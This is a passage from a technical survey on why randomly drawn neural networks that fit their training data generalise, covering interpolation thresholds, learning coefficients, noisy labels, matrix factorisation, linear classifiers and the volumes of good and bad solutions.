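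A small network illustrates the theorem. It has 20 inputs and computes a(b₁x₁ + … + b₂₀x₂₀), so it has 21 weights. If the teacher is the zero function, every setting with a = 0 is correct, and these settings have dimension 20. The threshold is therefore 21 − 20 + 1 = 2 examples. The network can fit one example either by having a = 0 or by choosing b so that the sum is zero on that input, and both sets of settings have dimension 20. After a second example, every setting with a = 0 still fits, but the others that fit have only dimension 19. These wrong settings have no volume within the interpolating set, just as a line has no area within a plane. From the second example on, a random interpolator therefore computes zero, although infinitely many other linear functions still fit those two examples.

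If the teacher is any other linear function, the correct settings differ only by scaling a up and b down, or the reverse. The teacher's set therefore has dimension 1 and the threshold is 21, though 20 examples are enough. So the same network with the same prior learns the zero function from 2 examples and every other function it can compute from 20.

Under three assumptions, each new example adds an equation that lowers the dimension of the set of wrong interpolators by at least one. First, the data are noiseless and some setting of the student's weights computes the teacher's function. Second, the inputs come from a continuous distribution. Third, the student and the teacher are analytic, which means that a convergent power series describes them around every point. Networks with tanh or sigmoid units are analytic, but ReLU networks are not. Two analytic functions that agree on an interval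 agree everywhere, so almost any new input separates a wrong function from the right one. By contrast, ReLU(x), |x| and x, the three functions that fitted the first example in the two-unit network, are equal for every positive x, so no number of positive examples can separate them.

For fully connected networks with the teacher's depth, Yoshida and colleagues obtain a threshold of one more example than there are constraints in the plain count for rounded weights. The running example has 6,111 constraints, so 6,112 examples guarantee zero error if the activation function is analytic. The bound for four-bit weights requires 169,500 examples to get the error below 10%. The numbers differ mainly because the labels in the first result are exact real numbers, each of which carries unlimited information, while a class label carries one bit.

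For deep linear networks, which have no activation function, the threshold is one more than the number of weights in the teacher, no matter how large the student is. This is unsurprising, because 21 examples in general position determine a linear function of 20 inputs plus a constant. Any linear network that fits them must be right, and the teacher has at least 21 weights, so the threshold always exceeds the number of examples needed.

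Yoshida and colleagues also show that near-interpolators, settings within a small distance r of the exact interpolating set, have an expected loss of at most (qr)² with high probability, where q limits how quickly the output changes with the weights. In experiments with linear networks of two, four and six layers, for each number of examples, they used guess and check to draw 1,000 settings with a training loss below 0.01. Test losses were low, though not exactly zero, once the number of examples passed the threshold. They reported a similar pattern for a small image network on handwritten digits, but that experiment is weaker evidence for the theorem because they had to find the networks by gradient-based training and estimate the dimension of the teacher's set from 30,000 trained networks.

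### The exponent of near-fitting volume

Dimensions settle which set dominates when the fit is exact. Real training stops at a small positive loss, and then it matters how quickly volume disappears as the tolerance shrinks. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes this with a single exponent. As *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) defines it, let V(t) be the volume of weight settings whose expected loss is within t of the minimum. For small t,

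V(t) ∝ t^λ (ln(1/t))^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m is its multiplicity. Halving t reduces the volume by a factor of about 2^λ, so when λ is small, a large volume of settings remains close to a perfect fit. The coefficient also determines how quickly the error of Bayesian predictions falls as data accumulate, so researchers use it as a measure of complexity.

In an ordinary statistical model, the best setting of the weights is isolated, and the loss rises around it in every direction like a bowl. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) notes that the learning coefficient is then half the number of weights. Neural networks are singular, meaning that at some settings, some changes to the weights have no effect on the function, at least to first order. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) explains that these settings have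 no volume, but the geometry around them governs learning when data are plentiful.

In the network with 21 weights, with squared error as the loss, λ is 1/2 for the zero function, because only one weight has to be close to zero. For any other linear function λ is 10, because 20 directions are constrained. Requiring the loss to be 100 times smaller therefore reduces the volume around the zero function by a factor of 10 and the volume around any other linear function by a factor of 10²⁰. In the two-weight network abx, both 0 and 0.5x have λ = 1/2, but the multiplicity is 2 for 0 and 1 for 0.5x. The extra logarithm from the higher multiplicity makes the ratio of their areas rise from 8 to 21.

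The exponent can vary among settings that compute the same function. The 21-weight network computes zero both when a = 0 and b is nonzero and when b = 0 and a is nonzero, but its local learning coefficient is 1/2 near a setting of the first kind and 10 near one of the second. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) describes the general property that the coefficient of a whole region is the smallest of its local ones. The local coefficient is also meaningful around a setting that is only a local minimum of the loss. This is useful because, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) points out, researchers rarely have access to a global minimum.

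Deep lifts put an upper limit on λ. As τ shrinks, only the intervals of the carried weights must shrink too, because a switched-off spare unit contributes exactly zero at any tolerance. If the running example's teacher computes the correct function exactly, the volume within τ of that function shrinks no faster than τ¹⁴⁰. Squared loss is on the order of τ², so λ is at most 70, whereas half the number of student weights is 511,500.

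However, the exponent leaves out most of the negative logarithm of the lifts' share in this example. About 169,000 of the 171,000 comes from the suppressed weights and does not depend on τ. Reducing τ from 0.01 to 0.000001 adds only about 1,300. A learning coefficient describes how volume changes as the tolerance approaches zero, but guess and check depends on how much volume there is at a given tolerance. Other researchers therefore estimate the volume around trained networks directly.

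## Data with wrong labels or no exact narrow teacher

The guarantees based on counting and on deep lifts require a narrow teacher that fits every training example. Copies of that teacher keep the same volume however many examples are added. But if even one label is wrong, such as "dog" on a photograph of a cat, no copy of a correct teacher interpolates the data, and guess and check rejects every copy it draws. The argument still holds only if some other small network fits the data, including the wrong labels. Madhow and Wang call such a network a witness, because its existence proves that the interpolating settings have at least a certain volume.

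A witness for noisy data has to grow with the data. If 1,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong, there are about 2^4684 ways to choose which ones, so a network needs about 4,700 bits to store a typical choice. In general, storing which labels are wrong takes about N·H(η) bits, where η is the noise rate, meaning the fraction of wrong labels, and

H(η) = −η log₂ η − (1 − η) log₂(1 − η)

The earlier bounds on the error were roughly −ln p divided by N. They approached zero as N grew because the teacher's −ln p stayed fixed. With noise, the numerator grows in proportion to N, so the bound levels off above zero.

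### Three kinds of overfitting

Mallinar and colleagues proposed names for three outcomes of fitting noisy labels exactly. Overfitting is benign if the test error approaches the best possible value as the data grow, tempered if it stays above that value but well below chance, and catastrophic if it is no better than chance. When the test labels contain the same noise as the training labels, the best possible error is η, because even the correct function disagrees with the wrong test labels.

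Most proofs of benign overfitting require more input dimensions than training examples. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) proves that overfitting is tempered for random interpolators with ordinary input sizes.

### A small network that stores the wrong labels

The networks take bits as input and use threshold units, which output 1 if a weighted sum plus a bias is positive and 0 otherwise. Every weight is 0 or 1. Each unit has a scale factor of −1, 0 or 1 and a whole-number bias. A teacher of this kind produces the correct labels, and noise flips a fraction η of them.

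The witness combines the teacher with a memory network that outputs 1 on the training inputs with flipped labels and 0 on the other training inputs. The memory can be described in few bits because its output on all remaining inputs doesn't matter. If 1,000 of 10,000 training labels are flipped, a function that outputs 1 on a random tenth of all inputs has a chance of 0.1^1000 × 0.9^9000, or about 2^−4690, of being right on every training input. A fixed list of somewhat more than 2^4690 such functions therefore probably contains one that works, and its position on the list takes only about 4,690 bits to write down, or 4.7 bits per wrong label. Listing the wrongly labelled inputs in full would take up to 100 bits per label if the inputs had 100 bits.

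Harel and colleagues replace the random list with a pseudorandom generator that a 14-layer network can compute. They prove that such a network can store any pattern of flips with about N·H(η) weights, plus terms that grow more slowly than N. Two more layers combine this network with the teacher and flip the teacher's label wherever this network outputs 1.

A wide student can contain a copy of this witness, with its spare units switched off by scale factors of zero, as in the count for rounded weights. If the student has far fewer units than examples, the spare units change the exponent in the volume bound only slightly, and the interpolating settings have a volume of at least roughly 2^(−N·H(η)). Such a student can still have many more weights than examples.

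### Where the test error settles

Harel and colleagues derive the test error from a limit on how much information the network can hold about its training set. Comparing volumes gives the same answer more directly. Suppose that noise strikes all inputs equally often, and take a function that differs from the teacher on a fraction e of inputs. It fits the training data only if every flipped example falls where it differs from the teacher and every other example falls where it agrees. The probability of this is

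e^(ηN) × (1 − e)^((1−η)N)

Suppose a fraction η of the N training examples are wrongly labelled. The chance that a function differing from the teacher on a fraction e of all inputs fits every training label is largest at e = η. There it equals 2^(−N·H(η)), where H is the binary entropy, which is about the same as the guaranteed volume of the interpolating settings. At any other e, the chance is exponentially smaller in N. With η = 0.1, each additional 1,000 examples reduce it, relative to that volume, by a factor of about a billion for e = 0.05 and about 10¹⁶ for e = 0.2. With enough data, nearly all the interpolating volume then belongs to functions that differ from the teacher on about a tenth of all inputs. Functions that differ from the teacher only on the wrongly labelled training examples also fit, but they occupy a negligible share of the volume.

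A random interpolator thus repeats the noise on inputs it has never seen. At a noise rate of 10%, it gives the wrong answer on 10% of new inputs when judged against correct labels. Judged against noisy test labels, it errs when either the network or the label is wrong but not both, which has probability

2η(1 − η) = 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%

If the noise may depend on the input, for instance by affecting blurry images more often, Harel and colleagues prove only an upper limit of 1 − 2^(−H(η)) on the noisy test error. This again follows from comparing volumes. A function with noisy test error e fits N examples with probability (1 − e)^N, and this probability must not be much smaller than 2^(−N·H(η)). At a noise rate η of 10%, H(η) is 0.469 and the limit is 27.8%.

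| Noise rate η | Best possible test error | Random interpolator, noise independent of the input | Upper limit for any noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2.0% | 5.4% |
| 5% | 5% | 9.5% | 18.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 18.0% | 27.8% |
| 20% | 20% | 32.0% | 39.4% |
| 40% | 40% | 48.0% | 49.0% |

The same values hold for the smallest network that interpolates the data. Explicitly preferring few weights protects no better against noise than a random draw, because that network must also store the flipped labels. Copying the label of the nearest training example likewise gives roughly twice the best possible error when noise is low.

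Trained networks seem to behave similarly. Mallinar and colleagues found in experiments that the error against correct labels rises about linearly with the noise rate. Nakkiran and Bansal observed that large networks trained on noisy labels reproduce the noise on new examples. In a 2022 theory of this behaviour, Shalev-Shwartz and coauthors proved that a second network trained to imitate such a network's outputs on unlabelled inputs can still approach the best possible classifier.

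### Sizes at which the theorem applies

The number of examples N has to be much larger than the square of the number of input bits, but small enough that inputs rarely repeat, since no function can fit two opposite labels on the same input. For 100 random bits, this means N has to be much larger than 10,000 but well below about 2⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵, where repeats become common.

The requirements on the student are harder to meet. It needs at least 16 layers, and layers wider than N^(3/4). But the theorem's error term grows with the number of units divided by N. With 14 layers of N^(3/4) units, this term stays above 1 until N reaches tens of billions, even ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors. The theorem therefore describes what happens as N grows without bound, and gives no usable guarantee for a data set such as ImageNet. Harel and colleagues trace the restriction to the size of their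 memory network, which a better construction might reduce.

The result also weakens with finer rounding. If each weight can take Q values, the upper limit becomes 1 − Q^(−H(η)), because each stored bit still uses a whole weight. With four-bit weights (Q = 16), the limit exceeds 50% once the noise rate passes about 4%. This is a weakness of the proof, since a memory that used all four bits of each weight would give a lower limit.

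### Wrong labels with continuous weights

Madhow and Wang study noise in ReLU networks with continuous weights and numerical labels. An adversary looks at the training inputs, chooses up to m of them and shifts their labels by a bounded amount. The student must fit the shifted labels to within τ, but its error is measured only against the true function on new inputs.

Madhow and Wang's witness is the teacher plus a "memorization gadget", which adds a narrow bump to the output at each corrupted point. Four ReLU units can make a bump that rises from zero, stays level and returns to zero. Each bump depends on only one coordinate of the input, so it could change the output at other examples where that coordinate has nearly the same value. To prevent this, they assume that the coordinate's values do not cluster too densely, and they let the largest allowed weight B grow as a power of N so that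 the bumps can be steep enough to isolate the corrupted points.

The gadget spreads its work over the student's D layers and stores about m/D points in each. This makes the witness wider, from w units to roughly w + m/D, and the deep-lift argument then applies to the wider network. By their Theorem 6, the error is, with high probability and ignoring logarithms, at most on the order of

W(wD + m)d / N

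where W is the student's width and d the teacher's depth. Without noise the bound was wdWD/N. If the teacher has five units per layer and the student has ten layers, wD is 50, so 50 wrong labels roughly double the bound. When the number of wrong labels grows sufficiently more slowly than N, the error still goes to zero.

When wrong labels are a fixed fraction η of the data, m is about ηN and the bound has a floor. Corollary 7 describes a student whose depth grows in proportion to N, so that each layer stores some fixed number k of wrong labels. Substituting D = ηN/k gives an error of at most about

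Wd(1 + w/k)η

Like tempered overfitting, this bound is proportional to the noise rate, but the factor W, the student's width, makes it much weaker than the result of Harel and colleagues. For a student with 1,000 units per layer, the noise rate must be below 0.1% for the bound to fall below 1, even without the other factors. The factor W appears because each unit in the memory adds as many as W connections that a deep lift must keep small. Harel and colleagues avoid this requirement by using scale factors.

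Another weakness, as Madhow and Wang point out, is that the corollary holds at a particular sample size. A wide range of sizes gives a similar bound, but a logarithm of N eventually makes the bound grow without limit, so the corollary doesn't describe what happens as data accumulate.

### Targets that no network matches exactly

Correct labels can cause the same difficulty. A half-space function, for example, is 1 on one side of a plane and 0 on the other. ReLU networks compute continuous functions, so every ReLU network differs from it by at least 1/2 somewhere. The noiseless theorem therefore does not apply for any tolerance τ below 1.

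A narrow network can do well almost everywhere, though. If z is the signed distance from the plane, two ReLU units compute

ReLU(Az + 1/2) − ReLU(Az − 1/2)

which rises from 0 to 1 across a strip of width 1/A and is exactly right outside it. Inside the strip, the error is at most 1/2. A larger A makes the strip thinner.

Madhow and Wang's Theorem 8 treats the training examples in such a strip as if their labels were wrong. It assumes a teacher that is within τ/2 of the target except on a set of inputs with probability κ, where its error is bounded. About κN training examples fall in that set, and the gadget corrects them. Ignoring logarithms and the factor d, the student's error is at most on the order of

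W(wD/N + κ)

The formula resembles the one for noisy labels, but κ can shrink as the data grow, whereas a noise rate is fixed. For the half-space, choosing A in proportion to N makes κ equal to 1/N, so only about one training example is expected to fall in the strip. The error then falls as WD/N, up to logarithmic factors. For a failure probability of 5%, the theorem requires a student with only 35 units if it has one hidden layer, or 11 per layer if it has seven. However, the range of weights in the prior must grow with N, so each sample size requires a different prior.

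### Trading the teacher's size against its error

Real data sets may well have both wrong labels and no exact teacher. Dziugaite and Roy (2025), in *The Size of Teachers as a Measure of Data Complexity*, drop the requirement that the student fit everything. Their learner draws from a Gibbs distribution, also called a Boltzmann distribution, in which the prior probability of each weight setting is multiplied by

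e^(−β × training error)

and then rescaled so that the total is 1. The number β sets how strongly errors count. At β = 0 the learner ignores the data, and as β grows without limit it becomes guess and check, provided that some setting fits.

Guess and check depends on the volume of the fitting settings. Here its place is taken by Z, the average of e^(−β × training error) over the prior. Suppose that copies of some teacher have volume p and training error r. They alone contribute p·e^(−βr) to Z, so

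−(ln Z)/β ≤ r + ln(1/p)/β

A PAC-Bayes bound for single draws turns this into a limit on the test error. The inequality holds for every teacher at once, so the bound can use whichever one gives the smallest total. By the count for rounded weights, ln(1/p) is at most M ln Q, where M is the number of weights that a copy must fix. With c = M ln Q + ln(1/δ) and r now the teacher's test error, the resulting bound has the form

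r + c/N + √(rc/N)

up to constants. Compare two hypothetical teachers with four-bit weights and δ = 0.05. One requires 1,000 fixed weights and has an error of 8%, while the other requires 4,000 and has an error of 5%.

| Training examples | Bound from the smaller teacher | Bound from the larger teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 15% | 24% |
| 10 million | 8.5% | 5.9% |

With little data, the cruder teacher gives the better guarantee, and with more data the more accurate one does.

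Allowing some training error also helps when labels are noisy. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, the true teacher has an error of 10% on test data with the same noise. With a moderate β, the bound approaches that value as N grows, whereas exact interpolators approach 18%. In the setting of Harel and colleagues, fitting the wrong labels reduces the volume by a factor of about e^(0.325N), while missing them reduces the teacher's weight by a factor of e^(0.1β). The interpolating settings therefore outweigh the teacher's copies once β exceeds about 3.3N.

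As evidence that the bound can be informative, Dziugaite and Roy took a network with only three hidden units that misclassified 14.5% of handwritten digits. Their formula limits the error of a Gibbs draw to 37.4%, compared with 90% for guessing among ten digits. This assumes that four-bit rounding would not change the network's accuracy, which they did not check. They also show how to avoid rounding by replacing the single teacher with a distribution over nearby weight settings and adding a term to the bound that grows as this distribution gets further from the prior.

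### What scaling laws imply about the teacher

With an exact teacher of fixed size, the error bound falls as 1/N, so doubling the data halves it. In experiments on large networks, the error usually falls more slowly, following scaling laws in which it is proportional to a small negative power of the amount of data. Dziugaite and Roy explain how this could happen if better accuracy keeps requiring larger teachers.

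They define the complexity of a data distribution, C(ε), as the smallest M among teachers whose error is within ε of the best possible. A smaller ε can only make C(ε) larger. When the best possible error is zero, their bound on the Gibbs learner becomes, up to constants and a term for δ,

ε + √(ε·C(ε)·ln Q / N)

for whichever ε makes it smallest. If C(ε) grows as ε^(−p) for some power p (here p is an exponent and not the teacher probability), the two terms balance when ε^(p+1) is about 1/N. The error then falls as N^(−1/(p+1)), which is a scaling law.

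| Growth of C(ε) | Rate at which the error falls | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| ε^(−1) | N^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
| ε^(−3) | N^(−1/4) | 16 times as much |
| ε^(−9) | N^(−1/10) | 1,024 times as much |

Dziugaite and Roy also use the bound to infer complexity from measured error. If the error falls more slowly than N^(−1/10), then C(ε) must grow faster than ε^(−9), because otherwise the bound would guarantee a faster decline. They regard this as evidence that standard benchmarks have high complexity, and hence that no small teacher comes close to the best possible error on them.

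The inference also assumes that gradient descent finds solutions about as good as a random draw from a Gibbs distribution. The bound applies to networks drawn that way, but the measured scaling laws come from networks trained by gradient descent. If training finds worse solutions, errors could fall slowly even on simple data. Dziugaite and Roy defend the Gibbs distribution as a model of training by noting that gradient descent with suitable added noise and shrinking steps converges to it. They add that the related results for a fixed step size do not yet cover high-dimensional models.

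Their measure also depends on the student's width because the count for rounded weights does, so the bounds are tightest when the student is no larger than the teacher.

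## Matrix factorisation: more width hurts random search, more depth helps it

All the narrow-teacher bounds weaken as the student gets wider. But they are only upper limits, so wider students may not actually do worse under guess and check. For a simplified network called a matrix factorisation, Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check does no better than a random draw that ignores the data when the network is wide enough, and that it almost always succeeds when the network is deep enough.

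### Recovering a matrix from a few measurements

In low-rank matrix sensing, a learner has to reconstruct an unknown matrix W* from n measurements. Each measurement is the sum of all the entries of W*, each multiplied by a known coefficient. If there are fewer measurements than entries, infinitely many matrices fit, and the task is possible only because W* has low rank. A matrix has rank one if all its rows are multiples of a single row, and rank r if all its rows are combinations of r rows. A 5 × 5 matrix has 25 entries, but a rank-one matrix of that size has only nine free numbers. Fifteen measurements are therefore usually enough for a learner that considers only rank-one matrices.

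A matrix factorisation represents the learner's guess as a product of d matrices, W = W_d ⋯ W₂W₁. This is a network with d layers, no biases and no activation function. Column j of W is the network's output when input j is 1 and the other inputs are 0. The width k is the number of hidden units in each layer. A network with one hidden unit per layer computes a rank-one matrix, so a low-rank target corresponds to a narrow teacher network. The student's hidden layers are wide enough for it to compute any matrix, including those of high rank. Alexander and colleagues also study versions with an activation function between the factors.

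Guess and check accepts the first draw whose mean squared error on the training measurements is below a threshold. The test error is the mean squared error on measurements orthogonal to all the training measurements. This test is harsher than those in earlier sections, which used new examples from the training distribution. After 15 random measurements of a 5 × 5 matrix, on average 60% of a new random measurement (by squared length) is a linear combination of the old ones, and any exact fit gets that part right.

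### Why a wide product ignores the data

Theorem 1 of Alexander and colleagues covers activation functions with σ(−z) = −σ(z), such as linear, tanh and sine. The weights are drawn independently from a symmetric distribution and scaled so that the entries of W keep the same typical size as the width grows. The theorem shows that, as the width increases, the probability that a draw that fits the measurements reaches a given test error approaches the probability for a draw made without looking at them. For Gaussian weights, the difference between the two probabilities is at most on the order of 1/√k.

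A 2 × 2 matrix shows what goes wrong. Suppose the student has two layers and computes

W_ij = (a_i1 b_1j + … + a_ik b_kj) / √k

where all the a's and b's are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The learner knows that W₁₁, W₁₂ and W₂₁ are all 1. If the target has rank one, W₂₂ must also be 1.

With a single hidden unit, W₁₁W₂₂ always equals W₁₂W₂₁, so the three known entries determine the fourth. With k hidden units, the correlation between these two products is only 1/k. Among wide students that fit the three known entries exactly, W₂₂ has a mean of about 1/k and a standard deviation of about 1. At k = 100, fitting the known entries therefore moves the average guess for W₂₂ from 0 to about 0.01, when the right answer is 1.

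The same thing happens in larger matrices. Each entry of W is a sum of many small random terms, so its distribution approaches a Gaussian by the central limit theorem. Different entries are uncorrelated because every weight is as likely to be positive as negative, and in the Gaussian limit uncorrelated entries are independent. A matrix of independent Gaussian entries with equal variances has no preferred direction, so the part of W that the measurements determine is independent of the part they leave undetermined. This argument does not hold with ReLU, because the hidden values are never negative and the columns of W stay correlated.

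Gradient descent does better on the same problem. Soltanolkotabi and coauthors had already proved that it recovers a low-rank matrix using a two-layer linear factorisation, with probability approaching one as the width grows. Their result requires a restricted isometry property, meaning that the measurements roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. Alexander and colleagues believe that the two theorems together give the first proven case in which guess and check generalises worse than gradient descent.

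However, the comparison changes the distribution of the weights as well as the search method. The guarantee for gradient descent requires tiny random starting weights, with a variance that shrinks at least as fast as k^(−13.5). Theorem 1 keeps the variance of the prior fixed, apart from the usual scaling with width. Guess and check with such tiny weights would hardly ever fit the data. So the theorems show that gradient descent generalises when it starts near zero, but not that it would generalise from every starting point.

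### Why a deep product is nearly rank one

Theorem 2 covers networks of fixed width and increasing depth. It assumes a linear activation, Gaussian weights, a restricted isometry property and a rank-one target whose norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is one. The prior also rescales each product to norm one. Under these conditions, an accepted draw has a test error below a constant times the training threshold, except with probability on the order of 1/d.

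The proof starts from the fact that a product of many random matrices stretches one direction far more than any other. According to a standard formula for Gaussian matrices, each additional layer in the long run multiplies the ratio of the second-largest stretch to the largest by about 0.87 at width 5 and by about 0.995 at width 100. The effect therefore depends on depth relative to width, and reducing the ratio to one thousandth takes about 50 layers at width 5 but nearly 1,400 at width 100.

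A deep product is thus close to a rank-one matrix, and its difference from the rank-one target is close to a matrix of rank at most two. The restricted isometry property ensures that the measurements of such a difference cannot be much smaller in norm than the difference itself, so a product that nearly fits the measurements must be close to the target in every entry.

The proof also has to show that fitting doesn't become too unlikely as depth grows. The Gaussian prior is unchanged by rotation, so the nearly rank-one products are spread evenly over the rank-one matrices of norm one. A fixed share of them is close to any given target, so the expected number of draws stays bounded at any depth. The failure probability falls only as 1/d because the first or last matrix may be almost perpendicular to the direction that the middle layers stretch.

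These assumptions favour guess and check. The prior already has the target's norm built in, and its bias towards rank one does not depend on the data. Depth helps here because it creates this bias and the target has rank one. If the target had rank two, very deep products would almost never fit closely.

### Experiments on 5 × 5 matrices

Alexander and colleagues tested both predictions on random 5 × 5 targets of rank one and norm one, with 15 measurements each. In every trial they drew 100 million weight settings (a billion in the depth experiments) and averaged the test errors of those that met the threshold. They ran eight trials for each architecture and reported the median.

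In two-layer factorisations, the error of guess and check rose with width until it matched the error of weights drawn without checking them against the data. In factorisations of width five, the error of guess and check fell towards that of gradient descent as depth increased from two to ten. Both trends appeared with linear, tanh and leaky ReLU activations, although the theorems don't cover leaky ReLU. Ordinary ReLU set so many entries to zero that too few draws fit the data. Gradient descent did well at every width with linear and tanh activations, and less well with leaky ReLU.

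The trends persisted with uniform priors, with rank-two targets and 22 measurements, and with measurements of single entries. Depth also helped without the rescaling to norm one that the proof relies on. For the rank-two targets, gradient descent did somewhat worse at larger depths, where it found matrices with a lower effective rank than the target. This was possible because there were so few measurements.

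"No better than chance" is a low standard in these experiments. For a linear two-layer student with this prior, a random draw has an expected test error of 0.24, while a matrix of zeros has an error of about 0.04. A very wide random interpolator therefore does worse on average than predicting zero everywhere, because the prior fills the unmeasured directions with noise.

The width experiments also used a loose threshold. They accepted any draw with an average training error below 0.02, and a matrix of zeros has an error of about 0.04. An accepted draw could therefore leave about half of the measured signal (in squared terms) unexplained. The main depth experiments used a stricter threshold of 0.0035, so the two sets of errors are not directly comparable.

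Alexander and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of Theorem 1. It fixes the threshold before the width grows, so choosing a stricter threshold at each width might still restore good generalisation. They rule this out only for a two-layer linear factorisation of a square matrix, with Gaussian weights and a target of zero. The proof uses an inequality about sets that are symmetric around zero, and the matrices with low training error form such a set only when the target is zero. The 2 × 2 example suggests that the conclusion holds more widely, because the student fits three nonzero entries exactly and still learns almost nothing about the fourth.

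Both theorems contain unknown constants, so they don't determine how wide or how deep a factorisation has to be. They also use different priors, because only the second rescales the product.

### Compatibility with the narrow-teacher theorem

The guarantee of success from Buzaglo and colleagues is compatible with the proof of failure from Alexander and colleagues, even though both apply to a rank-one target, which is a teacher with a single hidden unit. Buzaglo and colleagues' Theorem 4.3 fixes the student and gives a sufficient number of examples, which rises with the student's width. Alexander and colleagues' Theorem 1 fixes the number of examples and lets the width grow. Once the student is wide enough, the sufficient number exceeds the fixed number, and Theorem 4.3 no longer guarantees success.

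In the 5 × 5 experiments, the bound would be uninformative even at width 5, because 25 independent measurements would determine the matrix completely, with no preference for low rank needed. For a teacher with one hidden unit and a two-layer student of width k, the plain count constrains the five weights into the copying unit and the five weights out of each of the k units, which gives 5 + 5k constraints. With four-bit weights, these contribute 83 to the bound at width 5 and 1,400 at width 100, before dividing by the permitted error.

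The priors also differ, since Buzaglo and colleagues draw rounded weights and the matrix experiments use continuous ones. This is not the main reason for the different outcomes, because the infinite-width part of Theorem 1 also covers weights that are −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. Copies of the teacher exist in that case too, but their share shrinks exponentially as units are added, while the number of measurements stays the same.

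The difference in error measures matters more. Theorem 4.3 concerns the fraction of wrong class labels on new examples from the training distribution. In matrix sensing, the student must predict real numbers in directions orthogonal to every training measurement. The training measurements help only if the measured and unmeasured parts of W are dependent, and width removes that dependence while depth creates it.

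### Linear classifiers, which have no spare units

A linear classifier has no hidden units and sorts inputs by the sign of one weighted sum. Every direction of its weight vector gives a different function, so redundancy cannot make any function more likely than another. Randomly drawn classifiers that fit the training data can still do well on new data if the data are easy enough. Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney (2020), in *Good Classifiers are Abundant in the Interpolating Regime*, drew 10,000 directions that fitted 350 images of handwritten zeros and ones, with one weight for each of 784 pixels. Their algorithm sampled only directions that fit, which avoids the enormous number of rejected draws in guess and check.

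Nearly all of these classifiers labelled at least 95% of the test images correctly. On the harder task of telling shirts from trousers, about 60% of the draws reached 95%, and nearly all reached 92%. By adding misleading training points, Theisen and colleagues also constructed classifiers that fitted all the original images but got almost every test image wrong. Random draws practically never produced such classifiers.

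They explained the good results with a simplified model. They reversed the sign of every input in one class and assumed that any two inputs then had the same correlation ρ. With n training examples, the test errors of nearly all interpolators in this model concentrate around (1 − ρ)/(nρ), which is 2.6% for ρ = 0.1 and n = 350. They conjectured that errors concentrate around a typical value much more generally.

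Chen and El Alaoui (2026), in *How abundant are good interpolators?*, proved this conjecture for two kinds of Gaussian data when there are few examples per dimension, but found that the typical value can be poor. They point out that the fixed correlation in the earlier model requires the two classes to be further apart as the number of dimensions grows. When the separation stays constant, all but an exponentially small fraction of interpolators do worse than the one gradient descent finds.

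If two Gaussian clouds in 3,000 dimensions have centres two standard deviations apart, someone who knew the centres would misclassify 16% of new inputs. A typical interpolator of 300 examples would misclassify about 47%, according to Chen and El Alaoui's formula. The best possible estimate from those examples would misclassify about 38%, and gradient descent falls somewhere between those two rates. In Chen and El Alaoui's simulations, gradient descent misclassified fewer inputs than the typical interpolator at every ratio of examples to dimensions they tried, from 0.01 to 1, though the gap narrowed as examples were added.

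The reason resembles the problem with wide factorisations. Gradient descent that starts at zero only ever adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so the weights stay at zero in the other 2,700 directions. A random interpolator has random weights in all of those directions, and they obscure most of the information from the examples. The narrow-teacher bound isn't useful here either, because without a hidden layer the teacher has as many weights as the student, and the bound requires more examples than there are dimensions.

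### What depth adds when there is one output

*Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (Hanin and Zlokapa, 2022) derives the exact distribution of random interpolators for linear networks with a single output and Gaussian weights. Such a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and the vector of coefficients is the product of its weight matrices. The training data fix this vector in the directions that the training inputs span. In the remaining directions, the prior has no preferred orientation, so the rest of the vector points in a uniformly random direction and only its length can depend on the training data.

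Without hidden layers, even the size is independent of the data. With hidden layers, the fitted and unfitted coefficients share the same random scale, so the first carry information about the second. For networks much wider than they are deep, and much wider than the number of examples, the strength of this effect depends on a single quantity:

effective depth = (number of hidden layers × number of examples) / width

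A network with ten hidden layers of 1,000 units, fitted to 100 examples, has an effective depth of 1. As the effective depth grows, the unfitted coefficients take on about the same typical size as the fitted ones, which is the best guess that the data support. As the width grows with everything else fixed, the effective depth goes to zero and the data stop affecting the coefficients in unseen directions, as in Theorem 1.

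Depth has much less effect here than in matrix sensing, because a map to a single output always has rank at most one, so a preference for low rank does not favour one such map over another. Hanin and Zlokapa do note, as a heuristic, that a product of L random layers of width N behaves like a matrix of rank about N/L. This agrees with the calculation above, in which the depth needed for a nearly rank-one product grows in proportion to the width.

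The prior can supply a direction if it treats some coefficients differently from others. This happens in the diagonal linear networks mentioned earlier, where Buzaglo and colleagues found that random interpolators favoured sparse solutions only at greater depth. This may be because each input's coefficient is a product of one weight per layer. A single standard Gaussian weight has a median size of 0.67. A product of ten such weights has a median size of only about 0.002, although its root mean square is still 1 because a few products are very large. A randomly drawn deep diagonal network therefore tends to have a few large coefficients and many near zero, which suits a target that depends on one input.

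## Small image classifiers drawn at random until they fit

The theorems give no usable numbers for a real image classifier, but if the training set is tiny, researchers can run guess and check on one and measure the result. Two groups did this with nearly the same networks and images and disagreed about how much gradient descent adds.

### An early estimate of the volume of bad solutions

Both groups tested an earlier conjecture by Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, that training seldom ends in a bad solution because bad solutions fill so little of weight space. Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 twice on photographs of house numbers, from the same starting weights. One run was normal, and in the other the loss also rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. Both networks fitted every training image, but the normally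 trained one scored 97.1% on test images and the other 28.2%.

Huang and colleagues then measured how far the weights could move from such solutions, in 3,000 random directions, before the training loss passed a cutoff. The regions around good solutions had at least 10^10,000 times the volume of those around bad ones. The ratio is so large because small differences in width multiply over many dimensions. With 270,000 weights, about as many as in the ResNet-18 they trained on CIFAR-10, a region only 9% wider in every direction has roughly 10^10,000 times the volume.

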